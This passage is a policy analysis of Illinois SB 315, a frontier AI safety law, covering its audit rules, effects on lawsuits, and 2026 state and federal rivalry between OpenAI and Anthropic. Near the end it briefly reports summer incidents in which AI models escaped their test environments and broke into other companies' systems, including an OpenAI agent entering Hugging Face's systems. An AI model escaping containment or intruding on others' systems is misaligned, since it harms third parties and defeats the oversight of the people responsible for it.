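| January 1, 2028 | Publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers |
| January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later | Hire an auditor every year | Large frontier developers |

The version the Senate sent to the House has the same dates, so the confusion did not come from a late change. A developer that relied on the news reports could miss a reporting deadline in 2027.

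From 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. This gap should matter little for most of these companies, because California already requires them to have a framework.

The Act requires a developer to *retain* an auditor annually from 2028 but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If the first audit begins late in 2028, the public could easily wait until 2029 for the report.

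### How the audit works

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

These rules clearly exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but they may not exclude one that also earns large consulting fees from it, because the Act does not define "financial interest". If the developer dislikes what the auditor found, it can hire someone else the next year. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest among its staff and explain how it manages them.

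The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note taking and copying. A developer could use these restrictions to make a thorough audit difficult. But the auditor must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, so it could say in its report that the restrictions had hindered the audit.

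*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a check on compliance with the Act's obligations. The Act's text is narrower. It requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident deadlines, whistleblower rights and registration are in other sections. An auditor would therefore check whether a developer had followed the incident procedures in its framework, but not necessarily whether it had met the state's 72-hour deadline.

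The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. If a company promised in its framework to hold back any model that scored above a certain level on a test of biological weapons knowledge, then released one that did, the auditor would have to report that as a deviation, and the attorney general could seek a fine.

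Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary and send it to the state. It can first redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The publication requirement is an improvement on SB 3261.

State officials have no express right to see more of the report than the public might see. They can ask for access to it, but the developer can redact their copy on the same grounds. This makes it harder for the attorney general to judge whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general might still obtain it in a lawsuit.

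### Can the audits work?

Senator John Curran, the Republican leader, told the committee on May 13 that he saw nothing in the bill to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". He was right about that version, but the May 19 version addressed his concern by adding the rules on auditors' competence and financial interests. He later became a co-sponsor and called the bill "a bold first step".

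On May 20, after Edly-Allen had filed those rules, Ninia Linero of TechNet still objected that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial accounting, where the profession has spent decades working out its meaning. Frontier AI safety has no equivalent body of rules, and the Act does not create one or give any official the job of approving auditors.

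Linero's objection is strongest where a framework is vague. An auditor can check fairly objectively whether a company ran a test it had promised to run, but will struggle to judge whether it applied "appropriate" safeguards. The developer writes the framework, so it can make the audit less subjective by promising specific things, but it may prefer vague promises because they are harder to break. SB 3261 would have discouraged this by requiring the auditor to list any passages too unclear to check. SB 315 has no such rule.

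Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, had nearly the opposite complaint, that a company can keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model. He wants outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release. That would make the audits much more useful but also far more subjective, and TechNet's demand for agreed standards would then be hard to resist. Checking whether companies keep their promises is a sensible first step, partly because auditors can start before such standards exist.

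Others worried about cost, including Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies. He called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. This is a weak objection to the current law, because a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers. Kudon's better point was that the threshold will cover more companies as the industry grows. He also complained that Illinois, by adding audits, had broken with the principle that three states would start from the same framework. Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*, reported similar hostility when the bill was signed.

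Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, thought the requirements were modest for a technology whose makers could not reliably predict or control it. He supported the bill but wondered whether such laws would lead to stronger ones or "get locked in as the long-term norm". His worry is reasonable because both companies support matching state laws, and a standard shared by several states is harder for any one of them to raise.

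### What happens to lawsuits

Two provisions determine how SB 315 affects victims' claims. Under one, the Act creates no private right of action over violations. Under the other, Section 30, the Act's duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

Together these provisions leave ordinary lawsuits unchanged. If a man used a model to make a nerve agent, the victims' families could not sue the developer merely for publishing its framework late, but they could still sue for negligence, whether the attack injured 80 people or 120. Under SB 3444, a careless developer that had published the right documents would have escaped liability for the larger attack. SB 315 requires developers to publish them and grants no immunity for doing so.

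Section 30 was already in the May 11 text, filed the week OpenAI disowned the liability shield. The amendments later added the clause on private lawsuits. That clause reassured companies that the new paperwork would not lead to private suits, and victims lost little by it, because Illinois courts would probably not have found an unwritten right to sue anyway.

The Act could still change how negligence cases turn out, because it will produce evidence. A family could point to a published audit that found the developer had skipped safety tests, and could ask a court for the unredacted report. If managers had read the auditor's warning and done nothing, the family would have a much stronger case for recklessness and punitive damages. A developer with clean audits could cite them as evidence that it had been careful, but the jury could disagree.

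A family could also argue that breaking the Act is evidence of carelessness, but this would be harder than under SB 3261. The Act no longer includes the ban on dangerous models, so a developer can more plausibly claim that the statute is mainly about disclosure. However, the duty to follow a framework against catastrophic risk supports the family's argument.

### Preparing for January 2027

By the Act's first deadline, the emergency management agency must prescribe the registration form, estimate its costs so that it can charge fees, and set up channels for incident reports and confidential risk summaries. It will publish a list of registered companies, so the public should learn in 2027 which developers accept that the law covers them. The agency's first annual report, with anonymized incident totals, is due by January 1, 2029.

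Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, so a federal challenge is possible. No such suit seems to have made the news since July. If a court strikes down one part of the Act, such as the audit requirement, a severability clause is meant to keep the rest in force.

Levi and colleagues, who advise companies, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. This would let a company find and fix problems early, and the Act's publication rule would probably not apply to a voluntary audit completed before 2028. But a trial audit also carries a legal risk, because a company that learned of a serious weakness and did nothing about it would find it harder to convince a jury that it had only been careless.

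## July to December 2026: the contest moves beyond Illinois

On July 15, nine days after Pritzker signed SB 315, OpenAI published an essay in which Lehane asked other states to match the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic wanted each new state to go further than the last. SB 315 suited both companies because it copied most of the California and New York laws and added an audit requirement. The next state to legislate would find it harder to satisfy both.

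### Matching laws or stronger ones

Lehane had been promoting "reverse federalism", a national standard built out of similar state laws, since May.

Much of this standard already exists. The three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

According to Terms.Law (2026), a law blog that compared the two companies' strategies, Anthropic's theory is that if each successive state exceeds the obligations of the one before, standards will rise across the whole field. The blog also notes that OpenAI had pressed Governor Hochul to align New York's bill with California's model instead of exceeding it.

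Lehane wrote that states should not manage significant national security risks or "conduct highly technical reviews" that federal experts could handle better. OpenAI had made much the same argument in California. It has some merit for tests that depend on secret information, but little for the Illinois audit, which requires no security clearance.

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate went further. It would require big AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The evaluators would judge how dangerous the models were, not just whether a company had kept its word, which is close to what Scott Wisor had found missing from SB 315. Anthropic presumably supported the proposal, because it is almost exactly the next step in the company's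 plan.

Although OpenAI objected to some demanding state laws, it strongly supported California's Senate Bill 1119, on children's use of chatbots, in an August 28 letter to Newsom (OpenAI, 2026). The bill would require companies to determine users' ages, address safety risks before offering a product to young people, and undergo independent audits. Lehane had said that states should keep experimenting with youth protection. Anthropic had backed child-safety duties in Illinois that spring, so the two companies probably held similar views on this subject.

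The bill also suited OpenAI's business. Ann O'Leary, who signed the letter, wrote that ChatGPT for Teens already put the company's commitment into practice. She praised legislators for preserving access to features such as memory, which lets a chatbot draw on earlier conversations.

### Money in the midterm elections

People at both companies also spent money to influence who would write the next laws. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In May Lehane played down his role, telling Wired he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way", according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

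The connection was awkward for OpenAI because its president's allies did not share its position in Illinois. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in mid-May. Build American AI, the super PAC's nonprofit arm, expressed support only after the bill had passed, and the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, opposed it. Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, but a legislator could reasonably overlook the difference because the company's chief lobbyist had advised Brockman, even if only in general terms.

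In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation of corporate money to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The donation was more than 12 times the company's lobbying spending in the first quarter of the year, which Axios' *AI+ Government* reported as $1.6 million, a record for Anthropic. Axios also reported that OpenAI had set its own record.

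By late May, the super PAC Leading the Future had spent almost $1 million supporting Representative Ritchie Torres and hundreds of thousands supporting Representative Rob Menendez, both Democrats. That week it also endorsed ten more House Republicans. Democrats won back Congress in November and take over in January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). That result is a poor measure of whether the spending worked, because the group backed candidates in both parties.

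The change of control may have more effect on the legislation Congress writes. In the spring, Democratic leaders were already pursuing their own approach to AI, separate from the bipartisan talks that produced the first serious federal bill.

### Congress and the state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led those talks. In May Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer predicted that SB 315 would make that offer untenable and that any federal deal would have to include outside audits. Wisor thought safety advocates had "a stronger hand to play" with stronger laws enacted.

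In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its three-year preemption clause targeted state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a scathing critic of SB 3444, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written. Lehane was warmer and described many of the draft's provisions as "thoughtful and worthy of support".

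On July 23 the two representatives introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Both requirements resemble SB 315's, which supported Transformer's prediction and Lehane's idea that states could shape a federal standard.

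In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, with testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation "gates" before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Its support for gates was a change from 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, which required testing before release.

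Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was also the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. The same day, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft from Senate negotiators would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

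A federal duty of care would give victims a second claim if they could sue under it as well as under state negligence law. But if only the government could enforce it, and it displaced state negligence claims, victims could be worse off than under SB 3444, which at least did not affect claims over smaller disasters.

Two days later, safety and consumer groups including Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), they also urged Congress not to eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". The groups were now asking for more than Illinois had enacted, since SB 315 lets each developer write the framework that its auditor checks.

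### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented proposals from the company's "Advanced AI Framework", released earlier that year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The dollar and casualty thresholds match those in California's law and SB 315. As reported, the list leaves out chemical weapons, so the government might not be able to block a model that could teach a novice to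 make a nerve agent.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could have suspended the model, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators. It would also have had to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

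*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. A judge would probably weigh that harm anyway, since it would be the whole basis of the government's case. The stronger objection is that if the risk is imminent, the government may not have weeks to assemble technical evidence, most of which belongs to the company.

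The draft let outside evaluators certify themselves, an important way in which its rules were weaker than Illinois's. As in Illinois, developers could pay the evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft did require evaluators who found an imminent risk to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

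The draft would have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the three elements that Lehane wanted every state to adopt. It would have spared state laws on child safety and civil rights. SB 315, which Anthropic had endorsed five months earlier, would have lost most of its substance.

The FRONTIER Act then contained preemption similar to that in Anthropic's draft, which Hashim thought handled company security and the risks of automated AI research better. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought it would probably make a court order suspending a model harder to get than under existing law.

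Unlike the shield in SB 3444, this would have restricted attempts to prevent a disaster, and a bereaved family might still have sued for negligence afterwards. But the draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's strategy in the states, because it gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. With the state laws gone, only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

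After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. Anthropic backed down faster than OpenAI, which took about five weeks after the Illinois hearing, but both companies did so only after the public had seen what they were supporting.

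### The bills of late autumn and the return of liability

By early December Congress had three other serious proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, and Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy, of Utah, is its only Republican sponsor.

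| | Who would evaluate models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators that certify themselves | By persuading a federal court | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | By using a power to block dangerous models | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | By refusing the approval that every advanced model would need | Kept |
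| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | By order of the Commerce Secretary | Kept |

The last column shows how quickly the debate over state laws shifted. In June, the leading federal proposal would have overridden state laws for three years. In November, Jacobs called SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. SB 315 may have contributed to the shift by giving states more to lose from federal preemption, but the summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems, probably contributed more.

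SAFE would also take the opposite approach to SB 3444 on liability. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Hugging Face was such a third party when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems.

Like the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SAFE focuses on what models do by themselves, so it too might do little for the victims of the nerve agent attack.

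It was unclear in early December whether either company would support this rule. The best clue to OpenAI's view comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint published in June. The blueprint is probably OpenAI's, because it proposes the same kind of evaluation gate the company requested in September. It supports liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor".

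If the blueprint is OpenAI's, the company had moved from disowning one shield to opposing broad shields. But the institute called liability the hardest part to define, because the blueprint reduced it to a single principle and left others to turn that into a workable standard. The word "blanket" also leaves room for a narrower shield. Anthropic had offered in 2024 to accept some liability for weak safety protocols, which differs from paying for every unintended act of a model.

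At least one safe harbor proposed after SB 3444 concerned antitrust law rather than injuries. In comments to federal agencies in May, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a research organization, suggested letting OpenAI and Anthropic work together on safety evaluations without the risk of an antitrust case.

None of the three bills had become law, and most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress had passed SAFE in January 2027, those measures would have started in mid-2028, after the first Illinois audits were due to begin. The Trump administration's SI Force, a White House body, set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois requires them to.

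### What each company stood to gain

In September, the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke asked what OpenAI and Anthropic had to gain from warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. Burke's article, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, appeared while both companies were trying to shape how governments would control AI.

Critics usually accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that only established firms can afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt startups. A yearly audit could plausibly put smaller firms at a disadvantage, because they would have to pay for one too. In May Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, over 90 times the threshold for SB 315's main duties, so an audit would burden it far less than a rival just past the threshold.

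But the threshold also exempts real startups, and the companies it covers include OpenAI and Google, which can afford audits as easily as Anthropic can. The leaked federal draft also fits the charge poorly, because a company trying to keep rivals out would want strict licensing and expensive evaluations, and Anthropic proposed neither.

The draft supports a simpler suspicion, that Anthropic was protecting itself from the government. Hashim saw it as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. A company with that experience has good reason to want a judge involved before officials can pull its product, but the same protection would cover a developer whose model really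 was dangerous.

Critics who accuse Anthropic of seeking to entrench itself should say the same of OpenAI. Lehane warned that a patchwork of state laws would drain money from small companies, but the evaluation gates that OpenAI requested from Congress could be a higher barrier to a new competitor than anything in the Illinois law, depending on which models had to pass through them.

OpenAI's clearest interest is a single set of rules, preferably federal. Gizmodo accused AI companies of "doing everything in their power to work the refs", and said OpenAI was at the forefront. Lehane was fairly open about part of the commercial benefit, arguing that consistent testing would get advanced tools, which OpenAI sells, to government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and American allies sooner. Anthropic had similar customers in mind, since the government was reportedly negotiating a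 new contract in May for classified use of Anthropic's products.
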